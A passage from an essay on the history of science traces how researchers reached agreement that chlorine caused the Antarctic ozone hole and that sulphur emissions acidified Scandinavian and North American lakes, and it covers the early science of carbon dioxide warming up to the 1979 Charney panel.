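In 1985 about 150 scientists completed a larger international assessment. Cox, Wofsy and colleagues, in *Introduction and Science Summary*, reported that researchers had identified no significant new ozone-destroying cycles or reservoirs since the 1982 assessment, but recommended that the search for missing chemistry continue. Strong evidence that some chemistry was missing had been published about six months before the report went to the printers at the end of the year.

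### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had monitored ozone since 1957–58, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably, with the largest change at Halley Bay, 76 degrees south. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues put the Halley Bay loss at about 30% in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*. Ozone had been falling there since about 1975, but only in spring.

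Satellite measurements showed that the loss covered an area at least as large as Antarctica. Scientists measure total ozone in *Dobson units*, and 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, gives October averages for the zone between 70 and 80 degrees south. The average was 333 units in 1979, about the same as in 1971 and 1972, but had fallen to 240 by 1984.

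Another station, Syowa on the Antarctic coast, had recorded the decline earlier, with an unusually low total ozone reading of about 200 units in October 1982. According to a chronology by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), scientists first heard of this reading at a symposium in Halkidiki, Greece, and recognised its significance only the following year.

No model had predicted such a loss. Farman and colleagues pointed out that recent calculations for 30 degrees north had suggested little change in total ozone for at least a decade, and that researchers often accepted such results as estimates for the whole world. The winds in the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so the team looked for a chemical cause. They proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to chlorine. They were right about the chlorine and the cold, although later research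 supported a different set of reactions from the one they had proposed.

Many scientists had good reason to doubt that chlorine was causing the ozone loss. Chlorine in the stratosphere had probably doubled in about 15 years, but the reactions in existing models could not explain how that increase would cause a loss that reached 50% by 1987.

### Two rival explanations

One rival theory was that the wind had moved the ozone and nothing had destroyed it. Air normally sinks over Antarctica in spring and brings down ozone from higher up. If air had started to rise instead, it would have come from the lower atmosphere, which contains little ozone.

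Bowman (1986) argued from satellite data that changes in the circulation had contributed to the decline. A ring of strong winds called the *polar vortex* surrounds Antarctica in winter and breaks up in spring. The timing of the breakup varies greatly from year to year and has a large effect on monthly ozone. In September, ozone also increased in a belt around 60 degrees south while it fell nearer the pole, so the average from 45 degrees south to the pole stayed about the same. This seemed to fit a change in circulation, but its meaning was disputed because nobody knew how much ozone was arriving from further north.

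Scientists could test the wind theory by measuring gases that come from the ground and last a long time in the air. If air was rising into the Antarctic stratosphere, these gases should have increased there as ozone fell.

The second rival theory was that solar activity caused the Antarctic ozone losses. When the sun is active, nitrogen oxides form high in the atmosphere, and they might then sink into the stratosphere over Antarctica and destroy ozone. The theory had a precedent. In August 1972, a burst of protons from the sun had reached the atmosphere at high latitudes, and ozone there had fallen for several weeks. Calculations based largely on nitrogen oxides reproduced that fall well. If the sun had also caused the Antarctic losses, the air in the hole should contain unusually large amounts of nitrogen oxides, and the ozone should recover when solar activity declined.

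The chlorine theory predicted plenty of chlorine monoxide and very little nitrogen dioxide, because nitrogen dioxide combines with chlorine monoxide to form chlorine nitrate.

### What the aircraft measured in 1987

In 1986 researchers at McMurdo, an American station in Antarctica, found high concentrations of active chlorine and low concentrations of nitrogen oxides. Their instruments observed the stratosphere from the ground, so they could not compare chlorine and ozone in the same small parcels of air. *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (Physics Today, 1988) describes a larger campaign the following August, when more than 100 scientists travelled to the far south. Two research aircraft flew over Antarctica from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. A DC-8 measured the air from a distance, while an ER-2, which can fly in the stratosphere, took measurements inside the affected region.

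Hartmann and colleagues reported that chlorine monoxide was 100 to 500 times as abundant inside this region as at similar altitudes in the middle latitudes. It made up about one part per billion of the air at the highest altitudes the ER-2 reached.

The ER-2 measured chlorine monoxide and ozone on the same flights. In August, air with more chlorine monoxide also tended to have more ozone. By mid-September, as sunlight returned and ozone fell, air with more chlorine monoxide usually had less ozone, both across the whole region and in small patches within it. This reversal is what one would expect if chlorine destroyed ozone that was originally there. If the wind had simply brought in air that was rich in chlorine monoxide and poor in ozone, the two gases should have shown that pattern from the start.

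Other measurements counted against the rival theories. Levels of long-lived gases from the lower atmosphere stayed roughly constant during September while ozone fell sharply, so rising air could not have been a major cause. The solar theory required more nitrogen compounds inside the affected region than outside it, but measurements showed 0.5 to 4 parts per billion inside and 8 to 12 outside. The average ozone from 45 degrees south to the pole also did not stay constant in 1987.

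The link between chlorine monoxide and ozone was still a correlation, and Fisher had complained that statisticians made too much of correlations between smoking and cancer. But chemists, unlike doctors, could measure the speed of a reaction in a laboratory and calculate how much ozone it should destroy. At about 18.5 kilometres there was enough chlorine monoxide to account for the observed loss, if the chemists had understood the main reactions correctly. It remained puzzling that ozone was also disappearing at lower heights, where chlorine monoxide decreased sharply.

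Many researchers already favoured the chlorine theory before the 1987 expedition, but its flights provided the decisive observation. According to Physics Today, when the scientists met in Snowmass, Colorado, in May 1988 to compare their results in full, the data left no doubt that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone loss.

### How ice clouds release chlorine

The polar vortex keeps warmer air out of the Antarctic stratosphere, where temperatures fall to between about −93 and −83°C. At these temperatures clouds form even in the very dry stratosphere. Most of the chlorine is then in the two reservoirs, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which react with each other on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

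ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the ice, and the chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms that destroy ozone. Laboratory experiments showed that hydrogen chloride dissolves readily in ice and moves through it easily, so the reaction can happen quickly enough to matter.

The clouds also remove the nitrogen that would otherwise stop the destruction. Normally, nitrogen dioxide soon turns chlorine monoxide back into chlorine nitrate. Over Antarctica, ice crystals trap much of the nitrogen, and the larger crystals sink out of the stratosphere.

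Once free, the chlorine destroys ozone mainly through a different cycle from the one in the 1974 paper. The second reaction in that earlier cycle is slow at these altitudes because single oxygen atoms are scarce. Instead, two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine, and sunlight breaks up the pair and releases both chlorine atoms. Reactions with bromine, which comes partly from chemicals in fire extinguishers, accounted for another 5 to 10% of the destruction at the altitude of the flights.

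The ice chemistry also offered an explanation for why the hole appeared so suddenly. Steven Wofsy and colleagues calculated that for every molecule of hydrogen chloride that reacts on the ice, the chlorine can tie up two molecules of nitrogen dioxide. As long as there is less than half as much hydrogen chloride as nitrogen oxides, enough nitrogen oxides remain to return all the chlorine to its reservoirs. Above that threshold, the nitrogen oxides run out first and some of the chlorine stays active. Steadily rising emissions could therefore do little damage for years and then suddenly do a great deal. The explanation was still only qualitative, because nobody had tried to reproduce the previous 20 years of Antarctic ozone in a model.

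Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the gases responsible and how chlorine destroys ozone. But models built on their work predicted a gradual global loss of a few per cent, greatest at about 40 kilometres up. The greatest loss was actually over Antarctica in spring, between 12 and 24 kilometres up, and it grew to about half the total ozone there within roughly a decade.

The Academy's estimates covered the long-term average for the whole world, so the hole did not prove them wrong. But that average was a poor measure of the danger. Chemists had spent years refining their estimates of how fast gases react with each other, while the worst damage depended on reactions on ice, which their models did not include.

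### The Ozone Trends Panel

In October 1986 NASA, two other US agencies and two United Nations bodies set up the International Ozone Trends Panel to examine the Antarctic losses and a separate claim, based on satellite data, that ozone was falling rapidly around the world. More than 100 scientists took part. Watson, Albritton and colleagues explained in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the panel's 1988 report, that they had gone beyond the published literature and reanalysed nearly all the data from satellites and ground stations.

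The panel rejected earlier analysts' estimates from satellite data that total ozone was falling by about 1% a year, and ozone near a height of 50 kilometres by about 3% a year. The satellite instruments relied on a plate that reflected sunlight into them, and the analysts had made unjustified assumptions about how quickly the plate deteriorated in space. When the panel corrected the readings against measurements from the ground, it found that total ozone had fallen by only 2 to 3% from October 1978 to October 1985. Solar activity had also weakened over these years, which alone should have reduced ozone by 0.7 to 2%.

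Using the longer record from ground stations, the panel found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% from 1969 to 1986, after allowing for the solar cycle and a natural variation in tropical winds. In the winter months the decline was 2.3 to 6.2%, larger on average than the models had predicted. In 1984 the Academy had expected an eventual global loss of only 2 to 4%.

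The panel said that the northern decline might be "wholly, or in part" due to trace gases, mainly CFCs. But for the Antarctic, it concluded that the "weight of evidence strongly indicates" that manmade chlorine was "primarily responsible". Agreement on the cause therefore came in 1988, 14 years after the first credible warning.

The panel rejected satellite trends that would have made ozone loss look much more serious, and its conclusion about Antarctica relied on measurements that the rival theories could not explain. Both points count against the possible objection that Rowland, as a member of the panel, was judging his own theory.

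The panel also compared the theory with observations near 40 kilometres, where chemists had originally expected the strongest effect. Models predicted that chlorine and the weakening sun together would reduce ozone there by 5 to 12% between 1979 and 1985. Satellite measurements showed an average loss of 3% and ground measurements showed 9%, with margins of error wide enough for the two to agree. Models based on reactions between gases therefore described the upper stratosphere reasonably well, even though they had not predicted the hole below.

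### The 1989 assessment

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to limit CFCs, required regular reviews of the science. For the first review, scientists from 25 countries prepared WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989). They repeated the panel's judgement about the Antarctic in almost the same words but added bromine compounds as part of the cause. The measured amounts of active chlorine and bromine explained 60 to 100% of the rapid ozone loss in September 1987.

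The 1988 hole was much shallower than the 1987 hole. WMO suggested that differences in temperature might have affected the number of ice clouds. This helped explain how the hole could vary so much from year to year while CFCs rose steadily.

The assessment also reported evidence from the Northern Hemisphere. Early in 1989, researchers found 50 to 100 times the normal amount of active chlorine in the Arctic stratosphere but no clear loss of ozone. The Arctic usually warms before the sun returns, so the clouds disappear before sunlight can start the destruction. In the middle and high northern latitudes, winter ozone had fallen by 3 to 5% since 1969, and known natural processes could not account for the decline.

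By 1989, scientists had much stronger evidence about the cause of the Antarctic hole than about what would happen elsewhere. One of WMO's four main findings was that the models still did not adequately represent the ice clouds or the polar weather, and that nobody knew how far this affected their predictions for the rest of the world.

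## How did the claim that sulphur emissions acidify distant lakes come to be accepted?

Chemists knew that coal smoke made rain acidic more than a century before anyone persuaded governments that one country's smoke was killing another country's fish. The English chemist Robert Angus Smith published a detailed report on the rain around Manchester in 1852 and used the term "acid rain" in a book twenty years later. Sulphur from Manchester and other cities wiped out species of sphagnum moss in the southern Pennines, after which the moors dried out and eroded (Longhurst et al., 1993, *Emissions, transport, deposition, effects on freshwater systems and forests*). But according to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), nearly every later investigator ignored Smith's book.

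Other precursors came closer to the eventual claim. Norwegian salmon catches fell sharply in the early 1900s, and in 1927 Knut Dahl suggested that acid water might be killing the fish. In 1959 Alf Dannevig wrote that a lake's acidity depended on the acidity of the rain and on what the soil contributed. Between 1955 and 1963, Eville Gorham and his colleagues studied the causes of acid rain and its effects on lakes and soils in England and Canada. Gorham later said that a "thundering silence" greeted this work. The rule on first warnings is hard to apply to him, because he had published sound evidence and lacked only readers. Counting from 1955 would make the lag 13 years longer.

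### Odén's argument

Svante Odén, a soil scientist at Uppsala, had measurements from across Europe. In 1947 Hans Egnér had set up a Swedish network to measure how much plant nutrient rain brought to farmers' fields. He and two colleagues extended it to the rest of Europe in the mid-1950s, and in 1961 Odén added a network for Scandinavian lakes and rivers. The rain network's designers had not been looking for acid rain, so nobody could accuse them of choosing stations to support the claim.

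Scientists express acidity as pH. A lower pH means more acid, and a fall of one unit means ten times the concentration of hydrogen ions. Egnér's stations recorded rising acidity and sulphate through the 1950s and 1960s. Odén argued that sulphur from Britain, Germany, France and Poland was travelling to Scandinavia, where it acidified lakes and rivers and killed fish. He called this "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe" in a 1967 newspaper article and set out the evidence in a 1968 report.

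According to *A chronology of global air quality*, much of the Swedish response was critical because scientists understood little of the chemistry and physics involved. Sweden took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrial countries. Most members of its air pollution committee thought that sulphur dioxide was a local problem and that taller chimneys would solve it. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, was about to lose the argument when he reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had reached other continents. The committee then agreed that acid rain might be worth investigating.

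Odén's claim depended on five steps. Power stations and factories had to emit enough sulphur, the wind had to carry it, it had to come down as acid, the acid had to get through the soil into the lakes, and the acid water had to kill the fish. Nobody disputed the emissions, but a critic could refute the claim by disproving any one of the other four steps.

### Did the sulphur cross borders?

Cyrill Brosset, a chemist in Gothenburg, had found an early sign in the mid-1960s that air pollution could travel long distances. *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* (Hov and Grennfelt, 2025) describes his "black and white episodes", when soot or ammonium sulphate filled the air over Scandinavia as winds blew from the European continent. The episodes showed that some pollution came from the continent, but not what share of the total it made up.

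Eleven countries took part in the OECD study, which ran from 1972 to 1975. They made inventories of sulphur emissions and measured sulphur compounds in the air and rain. They then used a model of the winds to calculate where each country's emissions had gone. Nordic scientists also used reaction chambers to study how sulphur dioxide changes in the air, and planned experiments to follow tracers over 500 to 1,000 kilometres.

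The modellers presented the results as a "blame matrix". If country *i* emits Eᵢ tonnes of sulphur, and a share tᵢⱼ of it lands in country *j*, then the total falling on country *j* is

Dⱼ = E₁t₁ⱼ + E₂t₂ⱼ + E₃t₃ⱼ + …

Each term is one country's contribution. The emissions came from the inventories and the shares from the wind model. Researchers then checked the totals against the measurements of air and rain.

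An OECD study concluded in 1977 that sulphur compounds "do travel long distances in the atmosphere" and that emissions from elsewhere measurably affected the air in every European country. Its calculations attributed most of the sulphur falling on Norway and Sweden to foreign sources. Some governments still doubted the amounts, but Arne Tollan, who took part in the Norwegian research, told a symposium held by the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute that the study had ended the argument over whether long-distance transport happened at all.

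### Would less sulphur mean less acid?

Gene Likens and Herbert Bormann had been collecting rain and snow since the 1960s at Hubbard Brook, a forest in New Hampshire far from heavy industry. In 1974 they reported that precipitation over most of the north-eastern United States had an average pH of about 4. Pure water exposed to the carbon dioxide in air has a pH of 5.6, so this precipitation had about 40 times the concentration of hydrogen ions.

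Likens and Bormann also argued that the rain had become more acid about 20 years earlier, which was harder to prove. Researchers had collected the older samples at different places and analysed them by different methods. Dust had probably neutralised some of the acid in the 1950s, when drought caused dust storms in the Midwest. In 1983 a committee of the National Academies knew of only one site in North America, Hubbard Brook, with a long and reasonably reliable record.

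The present acidity of the rain was easier to explain than its history. Natural sulphur compounds, ammonia and dust can give unpolluted rain a pH from 4.9 to 6.5, and natural sources might account for more than half of the acidity of rain worldwide. But the National Academies cited an estimate that human activity caused 90 to 95% of the acidity in eastern North America. Rain was most acidic around the industrial Ohio Valley and the Eastern Seaboard, and no known natural cause could produce that pattern.

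The owners of power stations also wanted to know whether cutting emissions would help. Sulphur dioxide turns into sulphuric acid only when something oxidises it. If oxidants were scarce, much of the sulphur dioxide would never become acid, and removing half of it might hardly change the acidity of the rain. A widely used model had produced a similar result. The 1983 committee replied that the model had the chemistry wrong. In laboratory experiments, the main reaction in the air did not use up hydroxyl, the oxidant it depends on, so a shortage was much less likely.

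Field data supported the conclusion that acid deposition was roughly proportional to emissions. Thirteen years of weekly samples from Hubbard Brook gave no sign of a large disproportion. The ratio of sulphate to nitrate in rain was similar across much of eastern North America, and close to the ratio of sulphur dioxide to nitrogen oxides in the emissions. Since nitrogen dioxide turns into acid quickly and efficiently, sulphur dioxide apparently did too. European records did suggest a disproportion, but laboratories there had changed their methods over the years. The committee concluded that sulphate in the rain at any site should fall in proportion to the sulphur arriving there, but it could not say which power stations had acidified a given lake.

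### Was the land itself to blame?

In 1972 Norway began a research programme on the effects of acid rain on forests and fish, known by its Norwegian initials SNSF. When its scientists published their first results in late 1975 and early 1976, several professors at the University of Oslo attacked the findings. The leading critic was the geologist Ivan Rosenqvist. Representatives of foreign governments took up the criticism at a conference in June 1976.

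Rosenqvist argued that soil contains far more acid than rain brings to it. Norwegian farmers had been abandoning upland pastures, and heather and conifers had grown there instead. Dead leaves and needles from these plants form a layer of acid humus, so water running through it could acidify a lake even if the rain was clean. This was a serious rival explanation because it accounted for acid lakes without any foreign sulphur. The Norwegian government appointed Lars Walløe as the new chairman of the research programme and let him reorganise it as he saw fit. The programme's scientists set up small field experiments to investigate these possible effects.

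Part of the reply came from basic chemistry. Water leaving the soil must carry equal amounts of positive and negative charge, so hydrogen ions held in the soil cannot wash out in large numbers unless negative ions go with them. Sulphate is a negative ion that forest soils often fail to retain. In calcium-rich soil, it carries calcium out and the lake stays neutral, but in thin, poor soil it carries out hydrogen and aluminium. Rosenqvist could therefore be right that most of the acid entering a lake came from the soil, even though the sulphate that carried it out came from power stations.

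Fossils helped researchers work out when lakes had begun to acidify. Diatoms are single-celled algae with glassy shells, and different species live at different levels of acidity. Their shells accumulate in lake mud, so researchers can estimate the water's past pH from the species in each layer and date recent layers by the decay of radioactive lead. In 1983 Roger Flower and Richard Battarbee published results from two lochs in Galloway, in south-west Scotland. One, the Round Loch of Glenhead, lies in open moorland where nobody had planted conifers. It had begun to acidify in about 1850, as British industry was burning more and more coal.

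Battarbee's group then looked for a natural example of the change Rosenqvist had blamed. Thousands of years ago, peat and heath had replaced the trees around the same loch. In 1986 Vivienne Jones and two colleagues reported that the diatoms from that period showed no comparable acidification. The loch had always been somewhat acid, but it had become strongly acid only in the industrial period. Results from one loch could not rule out land use as a cause elsewhere, and conifer plantations do make acidification worse in polluted areas. But in both periods, the Scottish results were the opposite of what Rosenqvist's theory predicted.

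Richard Wright and his colleagues carried out the most direct test, at Risdalsheia in southern Norway. In 1984 they built a transparent roof over a small natural catchment of 860 square metres. They collected the acid rain that fell on the roof, removed the pollutants, put back the sea salt that clean coastal rain would contain, and sprinkled the water on the ground below. To check whether the roof itself caused any change, they covered a second catchment and sprinkled it with the untreated acid rain.

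Under clean rain, nitrate in the water running off the hillside soon fell, and sulphate followed more slowly over several years. The water also regained some of its ability to neutralise acid. Its pH rose only a little because natural acids from the humus remained, so Rosenqvist had been right that the soil mattered. But only the rain had changed, not the soil, plants or history of land use. At Sogndal, in a cleaner part of the country, the team added acid to unpolluted catchments, and the runoff became more acid. This was the kind of experiment that Fisher had complained nobody could run on smoking, since people could not be ordered to smoke.

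### How acid water kills fish

Even if sulphur was acidifying the lakes, something else might have killed the fish. Biologists at first suspected disease or overfishing (Rosseland, 2020, *The legacy from the 50 years of acid rain research*). Norwegian lake owners had long kept careful records of their catches, so scientists could compare the decline in fish with the chemistry of the water. By the early 1980s, fish had vanished from more than half of the lakes in southern Norway, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1983).

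In 1975, large numbers of brown trout died in the River Tovdal in southern Norway while the snow was melting. Snow stores acid all winter and can release much of it within days, so occasional water samples may miss the worst conditions. The dying trout gave physiologists their first good chance to study how a sudden rise in acidity affects fish. Acid water interferes with the gills, and the fish loses essential salts from its blood.

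Carl Schofield, who worked on lakes in New York State, suggested in 1977 that the main poison was aluminium, which acid water dissolves from the soil. Researchers later found that inorganic aluminium was toxic, while aluminium bound to organic matter was much less so. This helps explain why fish can live in some naturally acid brown lakes but not in clear lakes of similar pH. Laboratories in many countries soon added aluminium to their experiments.

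David Schindler's team tested the effect of acid alone by pouring sulphuric acid into Lake 223, a small, remote lake in Ontario. From 1976 to 1983 they lowered its pH from 6.8 to 5.0. The fathead minnow and a small shrimp, both food for lake trout, disappeared at a pH of about 5.8. The trout later stopped reproducing, and the adults grew thin. Dissolved aluminium did not cause these losses, so acid could destroy a fish population without it. The lake's algae did not become less productive, although surveys of acid lakes had led biologists to expect that they would.

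Eggs and newly hatched fish are the most sensitive, so anglers can keep catching large, old fish for years after a lake's last successful breeding season. Test fishing in some Norwegian lakes showed that breeding had failed nearly 20 years earlier. Recovery is also slow. Rosseland reports that models predicted an Atlantic salmon population would take 12 to 15 years to recover, and that one bad episode could add another 10 to 15.

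### When did the experts agree?

The first official finding was arguably a Swedish government study prepared for the United Nations environment conference of 1972. Eight scientists and experts, including Odén, estimated how much of Sweden's sulphur came from abroad and forecast that half of the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical pH within 50 years if emissions kept growing as before. If the study counts as an assessment, the lag was only four years. But the Swedish government commissioned it to put its case to other countries, and the group had to do much of the research itself. The OECD measurements had barely begun.

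The Norwegian programme reported in 1980 that sulphur from distant sources had acidified lakes and rivers in southern Norway and killed much of their salmon and trout. Here too, the scientists were summarising their own research. British officials and scientists did not accept the conclusion about fish. When the Norwegians presented it at the Royal Society that year, a senior member said British scientists would have to confirm every important foreign result.

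In *Atmosphere-Biosphere Interactions* (1981), a US National Research Council committee of 13 scientists became the first panel to review the evidence as a whole and attribute the damage to emissions. It found the circumstantial case against power stations overwhelming and recommended halving the concentration of hydrogen ions in the rain, which would raise the pH by 0.3, to protect sensitive areas of eastern North America. Agreement on attribution therefore came 13 years after Odén's report.

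The obvious objection is that the committee included Odén, Gorham and Lars Overrein, the former leader of the Norwegian programme. Its chairman was Schindler, whose team was still adding acid to Lake 223. The 1964 panel on smoking had excluded everyone with a comparable role. The Academies' 1983 committee confirmed the link between emissions and acid rain, but its task did not include determining what had happened to the fish.

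The White House appointed its own panel in 1982 under the physicist William Nierenberg, who was also leading a report on climate for the Academy. The members included Likens and Rowland, the co-author of the CFC warning. In their final report of 1984, they acknowledged large gaps in the evidence but advised the government to start cutting emissions, because the damage might become irreversible while scientists waited for certainty. One member, Fred Singer, disagreed more about policy than about whether sulphur acidified lakes. He was not convinced that the benefits of large cuts would justify the cost.

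The finding hardest to dismiss as partisan came from a joint British, Swedish and Norwegian research programme on surface waters, which ran from 1984 to 1990. Britain's coal and electricity industries paid for it, and the three countries' science academies organised it. The researchers added many details, including more diatom histories, but the main Norwegian conclusions stood. If consensus required agreement from a programme funded by the accused industries, it came in 1990, after a lag of 22 years. That year is a good date for the end of serious official resistance in Britain, but 1981 is a better date for the scientific finding, because the later experiments and fossils made the case much stronger without changing its main conclusion.

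This makes it difficult to name a single decisive observation. The OECD study removed the doubt about transport before the 1981 finding, and surveys of lakes and fish supplied most of the remaining evidence. The roof at Risdalsheia provided the clearest evidence against Rosenqvist's argument, but Wright's team built it three years after the American committee reported.

The United States also completed a ten-year national assessment in 1990. Its scientists chose lakes and streams by statistical sampling, so they could estimate how common acidification was instead of relying on the worst examples. Lawrence Baker and colleagues published the main results in 1991. They estimated that the sensitive regions contained 1,180 acidic lakes, and that acid deposition was the main cause in 75% of them. Natural organic acids were the main cause in most of the others. Among an estimated 4,670 acidic streams,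 deposition was the main cause in 47% and mine drainage in 26%.

J. Laurence Kulp, a former director of the assessment, had already summarised the research in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. He said the damage ranged from negligible for crops to modest for some lakes and streams. He was arguing about how serious the harm was, and his description is consistent with sulphur having caused it.

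### The forests that did not die

Some campaigners' claims went well beyond the evidence. In 1981 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, complained about a conservation group's statement that 48,000 North American lakes were "doomed to destruction". The most influential overstatement, however, was about forests.

The German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich had studied a forest in the Solling hills for many years. In 1980 he warned that sulphur was changing soil chemistry and releasing aluminium, which can damage roots, and that forests across Europe were in serious danger. In 1981 he told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that the first large forests would die within five years. A West German government report in 1982 found air pollution damage on 560,000 hectares, or 7.8% of the country's forest. Newspapers printed photographs of dead trees and predicted that the forests as a whole would die.

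Europe's forests did not die off as feared. Pekka Kauppi and colleagues calculated in 1992 that the volume of wood standing in them had grown by about 25% between 1971 and 1990. Nitrogen pollution may have contributed to this growth by fertilising the trees. The surveys had exaggerated the danger partly because inspectors judged a tree's health by how thin its crown looked. Drought, frost, insects and age can all thin a crown, and nobody had comparable records from before the alarm.

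The official panels had been more careful about forests. In 1980 the Norwegian programme found no effect on forest growth, and the Academies' 1983 committee said that nobody had clearly demonstrated any effect on land ecosystems. This caution makes their findings about lakes more credible, because they evidently did not accept every claim of damage from sulphur.

Ulrich was right that acid deposition alters forest soil, and some forests did die. The worst damage was in the "Black Triangle", where Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia met and power stations burned high-sulphur brown coal. Trees there grew in some of the most polluted air in Europe, so the damage they suffered was a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. Sulphur dioxide emissions in the area fell by almost 90% in the decade after 1989, and young, healthy trees have since replaced the dying forests on the Czech side.

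## How did human-caused warming come to be accepted?

Power stations emit carbon dioxide along with sulphur dioxide, but its effect is much harder to see. It warms the planet by a few hundredths of a degree a year at most, and temperatures vary by more than that without any human influence. An American panel accepted in 1979 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but no assessment body found that people had probably begun to warm it until 1995. This 16-year gap between accepting the mechanism and attributing the effect to people is the longest in the four cases.

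In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall found that oxygen and nitrogen, which make up most of the air, let heat radiation through, while carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb it. Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by about 5 to 6°C, depending on the latitude. He was mainly trying to explain the ice ages. He expected a large human effect to take many centuries and did not foresee how quickly fuel use would grow. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change* (2026), the world's population tripled during the twentieth century and fossil fuel use per person quadrupled, so emissions grew twelvefold.

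Callendar, an engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, used records from about 200 weather stations. He reported in 1938 that the world had been warming by 0.005°C a year for half a century, and calculated that carbon dioxide could account for 0.003°C of that.

Neither Arrhenius nor Callendar meant his work as a warning. Arrhenius hoped for "more equable and better climates", and Callendar thought carbon dioxide would help crops and hold off the next ice age. Callendar was also only partly right about the cause of the warming he had measured. According to the American Institute of Physics, scientists later attributed much of it to natural causes, because emissions were still too small to dominate. Many of his critics dismissed him for a poor reason, the assumption that nature regulates itself, but his evidence could not have settled what had caused the warming.

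### Two objections

In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström published an experiment in which his assistant sent infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide. When the assistant removed a third of the gas, the amount of radiation coming through hardly changed. Carbon dioxide absorbs only certain bands of wavelengths, and the air already seemed to contain enough of it to block those bands completely, which would mean that adding more made no difference.

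This argument was wrong because the atmosphere acts as many layers rather than one. Each layer absorbs radiation from below and emits its own, and much of the radiation that escapes to space in these bands comes from high up. Extra carbon dioxide raises the height from which radiation can escape. The air there is colder and emits less, so the planet takes in more energy than it loses until it has warmed enough to restore the balance.

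In 1956 the American physicist Gilbert Plass used an early computer and better absorption measurements to calculate carbon dioxide's warming effect layer by layer through the atmosphere. At low pressure, the gas's absorption bands separate into narrow lines with gaps between them, so carbon dioxide high in the atmosphere lets some infrared radiation through, and adding more of the gas blocks more of it. This answered Ångström's objection that extra carbon dioxide would make little difference. Plass estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3.6°C of warming, but the figure was unreliable because he had left out changes in clouds and water vapour.

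The other objection was that the oceans, which hold about 50 times as much carbon as the air, would absorb nearly all the extra gas. In 1957 Revelle and Suess used radioactive carbon to show that a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air for only about ten years before it enters the sea, which seemed to support the objection. But they also recognised that seawater resists taking up more of the gas. Dissolved carbon dioxide uses up the carbonate that helps the water absorb it, so when carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10%, carbon in the surface water rises by only about 1%. The ocean therefore releases much of what it absorbs back into the air.

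Revelle and Suess did not follow this through, and the Swedish meteorologists Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson explained the chemistry more clearly in 1959. In their 1957 paper, Revelle and Suess still thought that most of the industrial carbon dioxide had gone into the sea, though they expected the amount in the air to become significant if emissions kept growing. The paper is therefore rather mild for a first credible warning. Revelle spoke more strongly in public. Physics Today's *Climate change impacts* (2015) credits him as the first to suggest publicly that future warming might do serious harm, and he told a congressional committee in 1957 that southern California and Texas might turn into deserts.

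Measurements soon replaced the argument about how much carbon dioxide the sea would absorb. In 1958 Keeling began recording the gas on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from factories and forests. Its concentration rose from about 314 parts per million that year to 334 in 1979. The increase contained 42 billion tonnes of carbon, so an amount equal to more than half of the 78 billion tonnes emitted by burning fossil fuels over the same period had stayed in the air.

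How much warming this would cause was still unclear. Earlier calculations had balanced the heat reaching the ground against the heat leaving it, and small changes in their assumptions could produce almost any answer. In one version of his 1963 calculation, the German meteorologist Fritz Möller found that doubling carbon dioxide would cause warming of 10°C or more. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at a US government laboratory, solved this problem in 1967. They modelled a whole column of air, in which rising air carries heat upwards, and balanced the energy entering and leaving at the top.

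Manabe and Wetherald found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 1.3°C if the amount of water vapour stayed the same. But warm air can hold more water vapour, which also absorbs heat. When they let the vapour increase with temperature, the warming rose to 2.4°C. Their model also predicted that the stratosphere would cool, a result that later helped scientists identify the cause of the warming.

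### The panel of 1979

Official panels had considered carbon dioxide before, without reaching a clear conclusion. The US President's Science Advisory Committee said in 1965 that rising carbon dioxide might measurably change the climate by 2000. A year later an Academy panel warned against "dire predictions of drastic climatic changes". By 1977, when another Academy panel reported, models were giving roughly 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

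In 1979 the White House science office asked the Academy how far it could trust such results. Nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days in July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, started from a simple equation:

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

Here ΔT is the eventual warming in degrees, and ΔQ is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre. The last term, λ, is the extra heat that each square metre of the Earth sends to space for every degree of warming. If only the temperature changed, λ would also be about 4, and the planet would warm by 1°C.

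Water vapour traps some of the extra heat, which reduces λ to about 2 and doubles the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Including this effect, the panel put λ at 1.7 ± 0.8, which gave a likely warming of 2.4°C and a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C.

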